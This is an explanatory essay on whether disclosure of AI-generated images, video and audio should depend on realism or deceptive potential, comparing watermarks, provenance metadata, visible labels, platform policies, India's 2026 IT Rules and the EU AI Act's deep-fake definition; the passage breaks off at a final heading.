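# Should labels on AI-generated media depend on how realistic or deceptive the content is?

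## Marks, labels and the proposal to exempt unrealistic content

A growing number of laws and platform policies require disclosure that an image, video or sound recording came from AI. Disclosure takes two main forms. A machine-readable mark is a signal in or attached to a file that lets software detect that AI made or altered it. A visible label is a notice that AI was used, which people can see or hear without tools. Many of the rules exempt content that looks like a drawing, a cartoon or an animation, because viewers are unlikely to mistake it for a recording of a real event. Whether that exemption makes sense depends on which form of disclosure it removes and what the disclosure is for.

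On 3 January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and that day social media users shared a picture of soldiers in fatigues leading him away under arrest. The fact-checkers at PolitiFact reported that an X user had said he made it with AI, and that one Facebook post of it got 14,000 shares. A genuine photograph of Maduro in custody shows him in a light blue jacket beside the head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, who is not in fatigues. The fake is photorealistic, meaning that it looks like a photograph. If the same user had asked the same tool for a cartoon of the scene, with Maduro in thick ink outline and the soldiers as caricatures, the picture would have been stylised. It would have looked like a drawing, and hardly anyone would have taken it for a news photograph.

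Someone can reasonably think that both files should carry a machine-readable mark without thinking that both should carry a visible label. People arguing about "labelling AI content" often treat marks and visible labels as a single issue.

### How marks and labels work

The Maduro picture did carry a mark, the SynthID watermark that Google's image tools add. A watermark of this kind is a machine-readable pattern embedded in the pixels or sound itself, usually too faint for people to notice. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how an encoder makes slight changes to the content and a decoder later extracts the pattern, even if someone has altered the file in the meantime. A watermark holds little data, sometimes only a reference number that points to a fuller record stored elsewhere. Reading it requires the decoder, which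 a developer can keep private, license to journalists and platforms, or open to everyone. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page describes a detector open to anyone, which also recognises content from partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA.

Watermarks survive many edits, but not all. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran copies of the Maduro picture through Google's reverse image search, it flagged some as Google AI output and missed others. Cropping, filters, screenshots or photographs of a screen could explain the misses. The forensics researcher Hany Farid told the charity that heavy editing can damage or remove the watermark. Young and colleagues note that a skilled attacker can do this deliberately with very little visible damage to the picture.

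Provenance metadata works differently. It is signed information stored with a file that records how someone made and edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that calls these records Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) sets out the steps. The AI tool records that the file is new, adds a statement that AI generated it, logs the tool's name and the time, then signs the whole record cryptographically and embeds it in the file. Editing software that supports the standard can append later changes. If anyone tampers with the record, the signature no longer checks out. (Older kinds of metadata have no signature, so anyone can rewrite them.)

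A signed record can hold far more than a watermark can, but it is much easier to lose. A screenshot produces a new file without the record, and resizing a file, converting its format or uploading it to a site that strips metadata can also remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company puts both kinds of mark in its images because the metadata supplies the detail and the watermark remains when the metadata is gone. The C2PA design can link the two, so that someone checking a file can use the watermark to find the lost record.

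Neither kind of mark shows that a picture is truthful. An intact signature shows who vouched for the record, and whether to believe the record depends on how much one trusts the signer. A missing mark shows even less. OpenAI's public checker gives no firm conclusion when it finds no signals, because someone may have removed them.

The advantage of visible labels is that people can read them without a decoder. They can appear on the picture as a logo or a line of text, next to it as a platform's notice, or in the caption. (Companies often call a stamped logo a "visible watermark", but a logo that anyone can read is a visible label.) They are also the easiest kind of disclosure to remove. OpenAI put a logo on every video from its Sora app, and according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025), tutorials for removing it appeared within a week of the app's release. Captions can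 be lost even when nobody means to deceive. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, posted AI images of a fictional arrest of Donald Trump and, as PBS reported, clearly said in the thread that they were AI-generated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) found people resharing the images across Twitter, Instagram and TikTok as if they were "photos". Anyone can also forge an AI label and put it on genuine footage to discredit it.

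### Who applies them

Three parties handle a file before it reaches its audience. The provider is the firm that supplies the AI system, the deployer is the person or body that uses it to make or publish content, and the platform is the service where the content circulates. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, providers put machine-readable marks in their output, and deployers attach visible labels to deep fakes, which are roughly AI media that resembles real subjects and would falsely appear authentic. Most people in the field now expect this division of work.

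The provider marks a picture when it is generated and doesn't know where it will end up. The deployer knows the caption and the audience, but a deployer who wants to deceive people has a strong reason to leave the label off. Platforms are therefore important, because they can read the provider's mark and display a label without relying on the uploader's honesty. In practice, platforms still rely heavily on uploaders. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to disclose synthetic content that looks realistic and could mislead. The platforms usually label the output of their own AI tools automatically.

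Platforms often fail to label content that carries a mark. For a March 2026 audit, a journalist at Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of the posts. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Some of the failures happen because platforms look for the wrong signal. IPTC, the body responsible for a widely used photo-metadata standard, pointed out that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because those three were not checking the metadata field that Meta uses. Pinterest detected OpenAI's signed metadata but missed Google's. Platforms also remove marks. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms, all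 of them stripped out the provenance marker, and only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in the video's description.

So a rule about marks does not by itself put anything in front of viewers. It gives platforms and fact-checkers something to find.

### Two exemptions under one name

Because marks and labels are separate, a lawmaker or platform must decide on each, which gives four possible rules. Universal labelling covers all AI-generated content, however it looks. Tiered labelling applies extra requirements, or any requirements at all, only when content is realistic or deceptive. The table applies each combination to the Maduro picture and its imaginary cartoon version.

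| | Label everything | Label only realistic or deceptive content |
|---|---|---|
| **Mark everything** | Both files carry a mark and a label | Both carry a mark; only the photorealistic picture carries a label |
| **Mark only realistic content** | Both carry a label; the cartoon has no mark for a platform to read | The photorealistic picture carries both; the cartoon carries neither |

"Exempting stylised content" can mean taking away the cartoon's label or taking away its mark, and the consequences are quite different.

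If the exemption covers only the label, people scrolling past the cartoon see no notice, but anyone who wonders about it can still run the file through a detector. A platform can also add a label later, for instance if the cartoon starts to circulate with a caption that makes it misleading. China and South Korea already have rules roughly like this, with a broad duty to indicate AI origin and a stronger one for confusing or lifelike content.

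If the exemption also covers the mark, the cartoon leaves the tool with no trace of its origin, and nobody can reliably restore one later. A missing mark also becomes harder to interpret. OpenAI already lists several reasons why its checker might find nothing in a file that its tools produced, including an unsupported product, stripped metadata and a degraded watermark, and a style exemption would add another. The provider would also have to classify every output as photorealistic or stylised when generating it, without knowing the caption or the audience. (The table's marking rule depends on realism alone because the provider mostly can't assess deceptive potential, meaning how likely content is in its context and for its audience to be wrongly taken as authentic or true.) Marking everything would make this classification unnecessary. OpenAI's description of its own coverage mentions differences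 by product, model, export path, file type and date, but not by style.

The argument from deception gives little support to this wider exemption. An invisible mark does not clutter a cartoon or suggest to viewers that something is wrong with it, so they gain almost nothing when harmless content is exempt. A technical argument is stronger in some cases. Young and colleagues point out that robust watermarking methods are lacking for pure black-and-white images, which include many line drawings. But this is a reason to exempt only particular formats from watermarking, and metadata would still work on them.

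Requiring labels on all AI-generated content but marks only on realistic content is an odd combination. Every AI-generated cartoon would need a label for viewers, but without marks, platforms would have to rely on uploaders to say which cartoons were AI-generated.

### What a label is for

For visible labels, the answer depends on their purpose. *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, an MIT policy brief (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes two aims. The first, which it calls "process-based", is to tell people how content was made or edited, regardless of its effect on them. The second, "impact-based", is to make content less likely to mislead people by warning them that it may, regardless of the tools used to make it. A follow-up paper, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), prefers the term "harm-based" for the second aim.

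If the aim is to tell people how media was made, the cartoon has as strong a claim to a label as the fake photograph, since the same tool made both. Without that label, a viewer could not tell an AI drawing from one that a person drew. The brief offers several reasons to want process labels. Openness about origins may be valuable in itself. It is also often easier, and less contentious, to establish how a picture was made than whether it is true, and people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral statement about tools more readily than a verdict. These reasons all favour universal labelling, though experiments cast some doubt on whether viewers take such labels as neutral. The drawback is that the rule would also cover a lot of innocent material, such as the brief's example of a family photo from which an algorithm has removed strangers in the background.

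If the aim is to prevent deception, the cartoon doesn't need a label. Almost nobody would mistake it for real, and according to the brief, people may stop noticing labels they see constantly. This favours tiered labelling. But a rule based consistently on harm would also cover the large amount of misleading content made without AI, which tiered AI rules miss. Wittenberg and colleagues give the examples of genuine footage spliced out of context and a real image with a false caption.

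The two aims also lead to different label designs. A process label needs neutral wording and, according to the brief, probably should not affect how widely a platform distributes the post. A harm label ought to sound like a warning, and a platform might reasonably show the post to fewer people. Meta's "High Risk AI" label is a harm label. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that a post posed a material risk of misleading the public on an important matter at a critical time, and that Meta should have applied this label.

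Two White House posts show how the aims lead to different labels for content about real events. In March 2025 the White House posted an AI cartoon, in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli, of a woman crying in handcuffs during an immigration arrest, according to Axios' *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* (2025). In January 2026 it posted a realistic photo of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to show her in tears after her arrest. The homeland security secretary's account had already posted the original. When critics objected, a White House official replied that the "memes will continue". In *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, Huamani (2026) quotes David Rand, who co-wrote the brief. He thought the word "meme" was an attempt to pass the picture off as a joke like the earlier cartoons, and found its purpose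 "much more ambiguous" than theirs. A process rule would give both posts the same label, while a harm rule would single out the altered photo.

Many existing policies mix the two aims. The platforms that Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed ask for disclosure when content could mislead, which is a harm test, but viewers learn from the label only that AI was involved. If a cartoon has no label, viewers can't tell whether a person or AI drew it. When a realistic video does have one, they get no direct warning that the event may never have happened. The policies also use how realistic content looks to identify which content is risky.

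## Realism as the test

When a policy singles out "realistic" content, the word can mean any of three things. The content can have a photographic look, meaning that it could pass for a camera image or a sound recording. It can have a possible subject, meaning one that could exist or happen, whatever the style of the picture. Or it can show a recognisable person or event, meaning one that viewers can name. These properties are easy to confuse because fake news pictures often have all three, as the fake Maduro photograph did.

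But these properties vary independently. A photorealistic video might show an invented man accepting an envelope of cash. Redrawing it in ink would remove only the photographic look. If a dragon handed over the envelope, the scene would be impossible but still look filmed. If the man had a serving minister's face, viewers could identify him. The cases below combine these properties in ways that make a rule hard to draft.

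| Case | Photographic look or sound | Possible subject | Recognisable person or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic dragon | Yes | No | No |
| Cartoon of a real minister taking a bribe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Photorealistic stranger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real person's cloned voice over an animated face | Voice yes, picture no | Yes | Yes, by the voice |
| Fabricated screenshot or chart | No | Yes | Sometimes |
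| Video-game footage passed off as war footage | Often | Yes | Only through the caption |

Screenshots are hard to classify by realism because they are neither photorealistic nor stylised. A real text message appears as flat computer graphics, which a forger can copy exactly. A chart of invented unemployment figures likewise looks just as it would if the figures were genuine.

Only the caption links the game footage to a particular war. With an honest title, the same clip is ordinary gameplay, often made without generative AI.

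### India's definition

India has made realism a legal test. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) notified amendments to the country's IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February. The amendments cover "synthetically generated information". *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on the government portal Vikaspedia, gives the definition in the words of the rules. The sound or picture must be made or altered by computer so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true", and it must also depict a person or event so convincingly that viewers cannot, or probably cannot, tell it from reality.

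The definition requires content to look photographic and show a subject that could exist, but the subject need not be recognisable. The government presents the rules as a way to curb deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026), but the definition covers "any individual or event". *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (Nanda, 2026) points out that this includes realistic depictions of anyone, with no standard of harm. The definition also extends beyond AI to a good deal of conventional computer animation, because it includes content made "artificially or algorithmically" with "a computer resource".

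Tools and platforms must put a prominent label on content realistic enough to meet the definition and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata in it. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) summarises further duties for platforms with more than five million registered users in India. These platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label whatever they confirm is synthetic. Some synthetic content is banned outright, including sexual abuse material, false documents, and false depictions of people or events "in a manner that is likely to deceive".

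These rules require neither a label nor metadata for content outside the definition. Unlike the rules in China and South Korea, this wider kind of exemption means the cartoon doesn't have to carry a mark or a label.

The draft of October 2025 was much broader. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) covered any computer-made "information" that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true", and a chatbot's essay could have met that description. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that made submissions on the draft, traces what narrowed:

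- Text on its own no longer counts.
- Routine good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, is outside the definition.
- So are documents and teaching materials that someone prepares in good faith, provided that no false record results.
- Subtitles, translations and other aids to access are outside it too, if they leave the substance alone.

The ministry also dropped a requirement that labels take up at least 10% of the content. However, while the draft applied only to services where people create synthetic content, the final rules also apply to services where people only share it. The firm thinks this could include messaging apps and cloud storage.

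Under the draft, content needed a label if it appeared "authentic or true", as a chart of invented numbers easily can. Now it must also depict a person or event. Such a chart depicts no person and arguably no event, so on a strict reading it no longer needs a label.

Forged documents are harder to classify. A fake official letter depicts nobody either, yet the ministry's answers to common questions, in MeitY's *IT (Intermediary Guidelines & Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), list fabricated IDs, certificates and official letters among the synthetic content that services must prevent. Those answers have no legal force, but the exclusion for good-faith documents also suggests that MeitY meant the definition to cover forged ones, since it would hardly need to exclude honest documents from a definition that no document could meet.

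The details are still changing. Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026) reported that the government would give platforms time to install labelling technology before it enforced the rules strictly. Aryan (2026), in *AI-Generated Content*, reported that the ministry proposed in April 2026 that the label stay visible throughout the content. This would make labels harder to miss but wouldn't change which content needs one.

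### What the platforms require

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* uses all three senses of realism. Its general rule is that creators must disclose when they use AI to generate or meaningfully alter "photorealistic content", which is a test of how the content looks. Its examples don't all follow that test. Someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world needs no disclosure, apparently because the subject is impossible, while an AI-made missile in a fully animated video needs none because of how it looks. Many of the examples that do need disclosure involve a recognisable person or place, such as a public figure stealing something, a match between two real tennis players, or a tornado heading for a real city. Green-screen footage of someone floating in space is exempt as "not realistic", although astronauts do float in space. AI-generated music needs disclosure when it is the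 main focus of the video, though realism is hardly relevant there.

Since May 2026, how realistic a video looks has also determined where YouTube puts its AI label. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced that the label for photorealistic content would appear directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts. For content that is "unrealistic, animated, or slightly altered", including cartoons for small children, the disclosure is in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. If a creator does not say whether they used AI and YouTube's systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use", the company now adds a label itself.

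YouTube's earlier policy, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, normally put the label in the description but allowed a more prominent one on the player when the video concerned elections, conflicts, natural disasters, finance or health. The topic was a rough test of how much harm a mistake might do. The current page has no such provision, so an animated clip with false medical advice gets either no label or a less conspicuous one than a photorealistic clip of a beach.

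Meta's labeling requirement depends on the medium as well as on realism. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta may require a label on "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio" that was digitally created or altered, "including with AI". Its examples include a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market and a reel with a realistic AI voiceover. A landscape video in a cartoon style needs no label, and neither does any still image, however realistic.

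Under this rule, someone posting the Maduro picture to Facebook would not have to label it. Meta may still label images when its systems detect signs of AI, but detection failed for most of the images that Indicator posted to Instagram.

TikTok's rule covers images too. When it introduced its labelling tool, TikTok (2023) said that its policy required a label on AI-generated content that "contains realistic images, audio or video". Gearbriefly's guide for creators, *TikTok AI Labels* (2026), attributes the same test to TikTok's Help Center in May 2026. Creators may label anything that AI generated or significantly edited, and an earlier version of TikTok's support page counted painting, cartoon and anime styles as AI-generated content. But TikTok told Fortune (2024) that creators do not have to label cartoon-style AI content, as long as it does not break other policies, such as those on impersonation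 and misinformation.

A cartoon is more likely to carry a label if its creator used the platform's own generator than if they used another. TikTok, for instance, automatically labels content made with its AI effects, according to its *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*.

### Six cases under four rules

Applying each rule's wording to the six cases gives roughly these results. Several are judgement calls because no rule addresses every case directly.

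| Case | India | YouTube | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic dragon | Probably outside | Probably no duty to disclose; automatic label possible | Label if video, not if image | Unclear |
| Cartoon of a minister taking a bribe | Outside | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Photorealistic stranger | Label and metadata | Disclosure | Label if video, not if image | Label |
| Cloned voice, animated face | Covered; banned if likely to deceive | Probably disclosure | Label | Label |
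| Fabricated screenshot or chart | Forged documents banned; chart probably outside | Unclear | No duty if a still image | Unclear |
| Game footage passed off as war | Covered if lifelike; banned if likely to deceive | Gameplay exempt | Label if photorealistic | Outside if no AI used |

None of the four rules covers the cartoon minister, even though the cartoon accuses a real person of a crime. All four cover the photorealistic stranger, at least on video. The stranger is often harmless and might be an invented model in a brochure, although a romance scammer could use the same face.

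When a rule uses "realistic" in more than one sense, it can be unclear whether the dragon video needs a label. A YouTube creator could reasonably compare it to the unicorn and disclose nothing, but YouTube's detection system looks for photorealistic AI use and could label the video anyway. Meta's rule requires a label because the video looks filmed, whatever it shows. In India, a dragon on its own is neither a natural person nor a real-world event. But if the video includes a lifelike rider, it depicts an individual whom viewers could not tell from a real one, and on a literal reading the rules then cover the whole clip.

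Meta's and TikTok's rules treat sound separately from pictures, so an animated face does not exempt a realistic cloned voice from labelling. MeitY also lists voice cloning as a separate example of synthetic content. YouTube's older page required creators to disclose when they cloned someone else's voice for voiceovers or dubs. The newer page omits that example, but creators must still disclose when they make a real person appear to say something they did not say. Even then, because the picture is animated, the label might well appear only in the expanded description, where listeners who hear a convincing imitation of a real person would have to look for it.

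Meta's and India's rules are not limited to AI, so they can cover a clip from an ordinary game if it looks real enough. YouTube does not require disclosure for gameplay footage. This makes sense for the many people who post games as games, but the exemption applies whatever the uploader claims the footage shows. India's ban can take captions into account. Nishith Desai Associates include video with misleading text among the forms of prohibited deception.

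None of these rules covers genuine footage attributed to the wrong year. India has begun to address that separately. Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026) reported a November advisory that asks online publishers to time-stamp visuals more carefully.

### Why rule-makers choose realism

Despite these uneven results, realism is an appealing test, mostly because people can judge it from the file. Deceptive potential depends on context, which a provider cannot see and a platform knows only in part. A clip that looks filmed still looks filmed when someone reposts it with a new caption, and two moderators who know nothing about the politics of the country it came from should usually agree on whether it does.

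Software can do part of this work. A system that automatically labels videos under YouTube's policy must determine whether AI made a video and whether it looks photographic. A watermark or signed metadata can show that AI made it. Judging whether it looks photographic takes a classifier, but the evidence is in the pixels. Deciding whether a scene could happen requires some knowledge of the world, and deciding whether viewers would recognise a person requires a face or voice for comparison. Automated enforcement therefore tends to rely on photographic look, which puts the dragon at risk of getting a label.

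Nanda doubts that AI systems can reliably apply legal standards based on perception and expects them to remove too much, especially satire and parody, which depend on context. This concern applies less to a rule based only on how content looks, because software can recognize a drawing without detecting whether it is satirical.

A realism test also exempts most creative work. An illustrator who makes AI watercolours or an animator with a talking fox can tell immediately that the rule does not apply to them. A rule that covered every AI image would make these artists go through a disclosure process for pictures that deceive nobody. According to ThePrint (2026), MeitY likewise explained in its FAQ that AI-made content falls under India's definition only when it appears real and viewers are likely to find it indistinguishable from a real person or event.

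In *Trust Traceability and Transparency* (2026), the American Chamber of Commerce in India (AMCHAM India) praises the Indian definition for being based on the content's effect on a reasonable viewer instead of the technique used to make it. This makes the definition durable, because MeitY does not have to amend the rules each time someone invents a new kind of generator. AMCHAM India represents American companies in India, including technology firms, so it has an interest in a test that leaves out routine uses of AI, but its point about durability is sound.

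### What realism misses and what it catches

A test based on photographic look fails most clearly on a screenshot of a message that a minister never sent. The screenshot can look identical to a real one, yet Meta's rule doesn't require a label because it is a still image. One defence is that other policies apply alongside disclosure rules. TikTok's cartoon exemption is subject to its policies on impersonation and misinformation, and YouTube applies its Community Guidelines to all content, AI or not. But to enforce those policies, someone has to find out whether the content is false or harmful, which a realism test was supposed to make unnecessary.

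A better repair is for moderators to ask whether the content looks like a genuine item of its kind, comparing a fake screenshot with real screenshots and a fake chart with real charts. India's draft wording, "authentic or true", came close to this, and the EU's definition of a deep fake uses similar terms. Moderators could still apply much of the test by examining the file. How far people believe fabricated charts and documents is an empirical question, but their flat graphics are no reason to assume they are safe.

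With this repair, the cartoon of the bribed minister would still not need a label, and perhaps it should not. Viewers know they are looking at a drawing. If the cartoon misleads them, it does so through a false allegation that a human cartoonist could also make. Viewers would learn from an "AI-generated" label how the picture was made, but not whether the minister took the money. Listeners to the cloned voice, however, are mistaken about its origin, because they think the person spoke. If the aim is to prevent deception, it is wrong to exempt the voice under the realism test, but there is a fair case for exempting the cartoon.

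The test also catches a lot of content that harms nobody, such as Meta's outdoor market video. YouTube's AI surfer in a Maui travel promotion is arguably another example, although it could mislead a tourist choosing a beach. Both videos should carry a process label, but a harm label on either would be a false alarm.

Unnecessary labels may do creators little harm. YouTube tells them that disclosure will not limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. The larger problem could be that users stop paying attention to labels. Nishith Desai Associates expects this to happen in India, because the rules do not make clear when a platform is liable for missing something, and cautious platforms will therefore label too much.

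In India, a wrong judgement can have much worse consequences for the user than a label. Nanda objects that "realism is not coterminous with deception", and that a realistic depiction with a mere potential to deceive may already break the rules. Platforms can remove the content, suspend the account and, in some cases, disclose the user's identity to the complainant. The rules give them only three hours to act on a government order and two hours to act on certain complaints, including those about impersonation.

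Vikaspedia's plain-language summary adds to the confusion by describing synthetic content as realistic media that "may deceive viewers into believing that it is genuine", a condition that does not appear in the definition. If officials read realism as a sign of deception, they could easily move from labelling content to banning it. A low threshold that is easy to defend for adding a line of text under a video is much harder to defend for removing the video.

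### A threshold that moves

Realism depends partly on the viewer. Fortune recalled that an AI photo of the pop star Katy Perry at the 2024 Met Gala fooled her mother. Footage from a war game may look like real combat to someone who has never seen the game, though a player will recognise it at once. Nishith Desai Associates expect the same difficulty with satire, re-enactments and embellished content, where people may disagree about whether something is indistinguishable from reality.

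Whether a clip seems real also depends on when people watch it. As viewers get used to a particular generator's output, clips that once passed for footage begin to look artificial. A file that met India's definition when someone uploaded it might not meet it two years later, even if the file is unchanged. If people came to doubt all video, hardly anything would be "likely to be perceived" as real, and the rule would appear to cover less just when fakes were most realistic.

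The Indian wording concerns whether viewers can tell synthetic content from real content, so the worry about suspicion is based on a misreading. Someone who doubts everything still cannot tell the two apart. Content would fall outside the definition only if viewers got better at spotting fakes, and they would then have less need of a warning. If the aim is to prevent deception, losing the label would do little harm.

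That answer works less well when some viewers are better than others at spotting AI-generated media. Young people who spend hours a day on video apps may learn to recognize a generator's output long before their grandparents do, and a rule based on the average viewer would drop the label while the grandparents still needed it. AMCHAM India treats the standard as objective, based on a reasonable viewer, but concedes that content may convince some audiences and not others. It wants the ministry or the courts to set consistent benchmarks, particularly for imperfect fakes that could still deceive.

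Platforms can get round this in practice by using a classifier that applies the same cut-off to every upload, and YouTube lets creators correct most labels they think are wrong. But someone still has to choose the cut-off, and users cannot see where it is. A regulator could instead specify which viewers to protect, such as the least practised viewers a video is likely to reach. Moderators would then need to know where the video would be shown and who would see it, so they could no longer decide from the file alone.

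## Deceptive potential as a legal test

The European Union's AI Act comes close to protecting the least practised viewers that a video is likely to reach. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to disclose that AI made or altered a deep fake. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI made or altered and that meets two conditions. It must resemble people, things, places, other entities or events that are "existing", and it must give a person the false impression that it is authentic or truthful. The definition contains no reference to realism or style. The visible label depends on deceptive potential, but Article 50(2) requires providers to add machine-readable marks whether or not the content could deceive anyone.

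The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, give the fullest account of how to apply the definition. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Who has to label

The duty covers only people and organisations that use AI professionally. The Commission excludes individuals who make deep fakes in a personal capacity, even if they share them on social media. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions, the exclusion ends once someone regularly earns money from the activity. A private individual who posted something like the Maduro picture today would not have to label it, however many people it fooled, but an influencer who made a living from such posts would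 have to.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, which went out for consultation in May 2026, was stricter about political content. In one of its examples, someone who publicly shared a deep fake of the local mayor to criticise council policy had to label it. The final text drops that example. This leaves a large gap in the labelling duty that has nothing to do with how deceptive the content is.

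Platforms don't count as deployers of what their users upload. However, the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, lists prominent marking of similar content among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, whatever tool someone used to make it. For example, game footage passed off as war footage falls outside the AI Act if nobody used AI to make or alter it, but a very large platform may still have reason to label it.

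### The four criteria

The Commission divides the definition into four criteria, and a deep fake must meet all of them. The first is resemblance, which must be "appreciable" under the Act's explanatory recitals. The Commission takes this to mean a high level of similarity, though the content and its subject need not be identical. Deployers have to compare the two objectively, looking at distinctive features.

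The second criterion is that the subject must be "existing". *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) discussed whether this meant that a face had to belong to a real person or only had to look like a real person's. On the strict reading, a photorealistic but invented person would never need a label. *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes* (Łabuz, 2025) argued for interpreting the word in light of the law's purpose. The Commission has now taken the broader view that the subject need only resemble something that exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", because invented but believable subjects can also deceive people. This covers the invented person, but generally not dragons, elephants driving cars or people flying unaided.

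The third criterion requires the content to depict persons, objects, places, entities or events, which excludes little. "Persons" includes invented avatars and a person's voice, "entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" can be as ordinary as someone providing a professional service. A fabricated screenshot of a minister's message is harder to classify because the Commission defines objects as material items. A deployer would probably have to treat the supposed exchange of messages as an event.

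Content can meet the fourth criterion, false appearance, if it falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful. Authenticity is about where the content came from and how it was made, for instance whether a recording captures a real person speaking. Truthfulness is about whether what the content conveys is correct.

A podcast might use a clone of its presenter's voice to read an accurate news bulletin, even though the presenter never said the words. The Commission includes cloned podcast voices discussing the news among its examples of deep fakes, and does not require the news to be false.

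Conversely, shoppers may realise that a computer generated the burger pictured on a wrapper and still expect the one inside to be that thick. The Commission counts an AI-generated product image as a deep fake if it can mislead people about the product, for example by making it look more appealing than it is. A food stylist could create the same false impression without AI, and so without an AI label. The label also wouldn't tell shoppers that the real burger is thinner. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that EU law already banned most misleading commercial practices of this kind, and suggested that consumer protection authorities might be better placed to enforce any extra rules.

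The Commission also says that an AI-generated cartoon of an existing image depicting a historical event is not a deep fake. It doesn't explain why, but the example is clear on both branches of the test, because nobody would mistake the cartoon for a recording and the event really happened.

The cartoon of a minister taking a bribe is harder to classify. Nobody would mistake it for a recording, but some viewers might believe that the minister took the money, so it could falsely appear truthful. The resemblance criterion doesn't clearly exclude it either, because a caricature exaggerates the distinctive features that the Commission tells deployers to compare. The cartoon probably needs no label, because the Commission defines persons as "realistic" human beings and events as "realistic" scenes. But the word "realistic" comes from the guidelines, and a court could read the Act differently.

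### Context and audience

Under the fourth criterion, a deployer must consider the content as a whole: how closely it resembles its subject, what message it conveys, where it will appear, who is likely to encounter it and what they expect. The Commission says that AI backgrounds and ordinary special effects are unlikely to make a film deceptive, because audiences do not expect the scenery behind an actor to be real. An AI-generated actor or a digitally de-aged star is more likely to do so, although films can use a less intrusive form of disclosure.

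Similarly, an advertisement that shows a real car in front of AI-generated scenery is not a deep fake, even if the whole picture is photorealistic, provided that it doesn't mislead people about the car. The Commission accepts that a high degree of photorealism makes an image or video more likely to count as a deep fake, but says that it is "not determinative". India's rules, by contrast, require a label on a convincing depiction of a person or event regardless of what the audience expects.

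The deployer's intentions don't matter. The Commission's examples of deep fakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. Consent makes no difference either, as the law firm Reed Smith points out. The executive may have approved every word, but employees could still think they were watching a recording.

The Act requires the content to fool "a person" but doesn't specify who. For chatbots, Article 50(1) uses the standard of a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, and the Commission bases its test on an average member of the likely audience. The Commission rejects that approach for deep fakes. Meding and Sorge had noted the argument that "a person" considerably widens the definition, because children may believe images that adults would not. The Commission agrees that content may count as a deep fake if it misleads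 only one part of the foreseeable audience, such as children, elderly people or people with little experience of digital media.

The test considers only viewers who are reasonably foreseeable. A company that puts a video in its staff newsletter doesn't have to assume that the general public will see it, but almost anyone is a foreseeable viewer of a public social media feed. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) applied the criteria to 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They judged each post as someone with low digital literacy would see it, watching once at normal speed. Under this approach, a post counts as deceptive if it would mislead the least experienced viewers, even if it wouldn't mislead others.

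Several of these points were new in July:

| Point | May draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| "Existing" subjects | Can exist or could have existed | Exist, can plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed |
| Impossible subjects | Outside the definition | Outside if they "have no potential to mislead" |
| Photorealism | No stated weight | Makes a deep fake more likely, but does not decide the matter |
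| Audience | People who may be exposed to the content | People whose exposure is reasonably foreseeable; misleading some of them may suffice |
| Product images | Colour correction and similar edits usually minor | Also lists a flattering AI product image as a deep fake |

The limit on the audience and the word "plausibly" narrow the definition. The product image broadens it, and the new wording on impossible subjects could too, depending on how a court reads that wording.

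### An animated politician with a real voice

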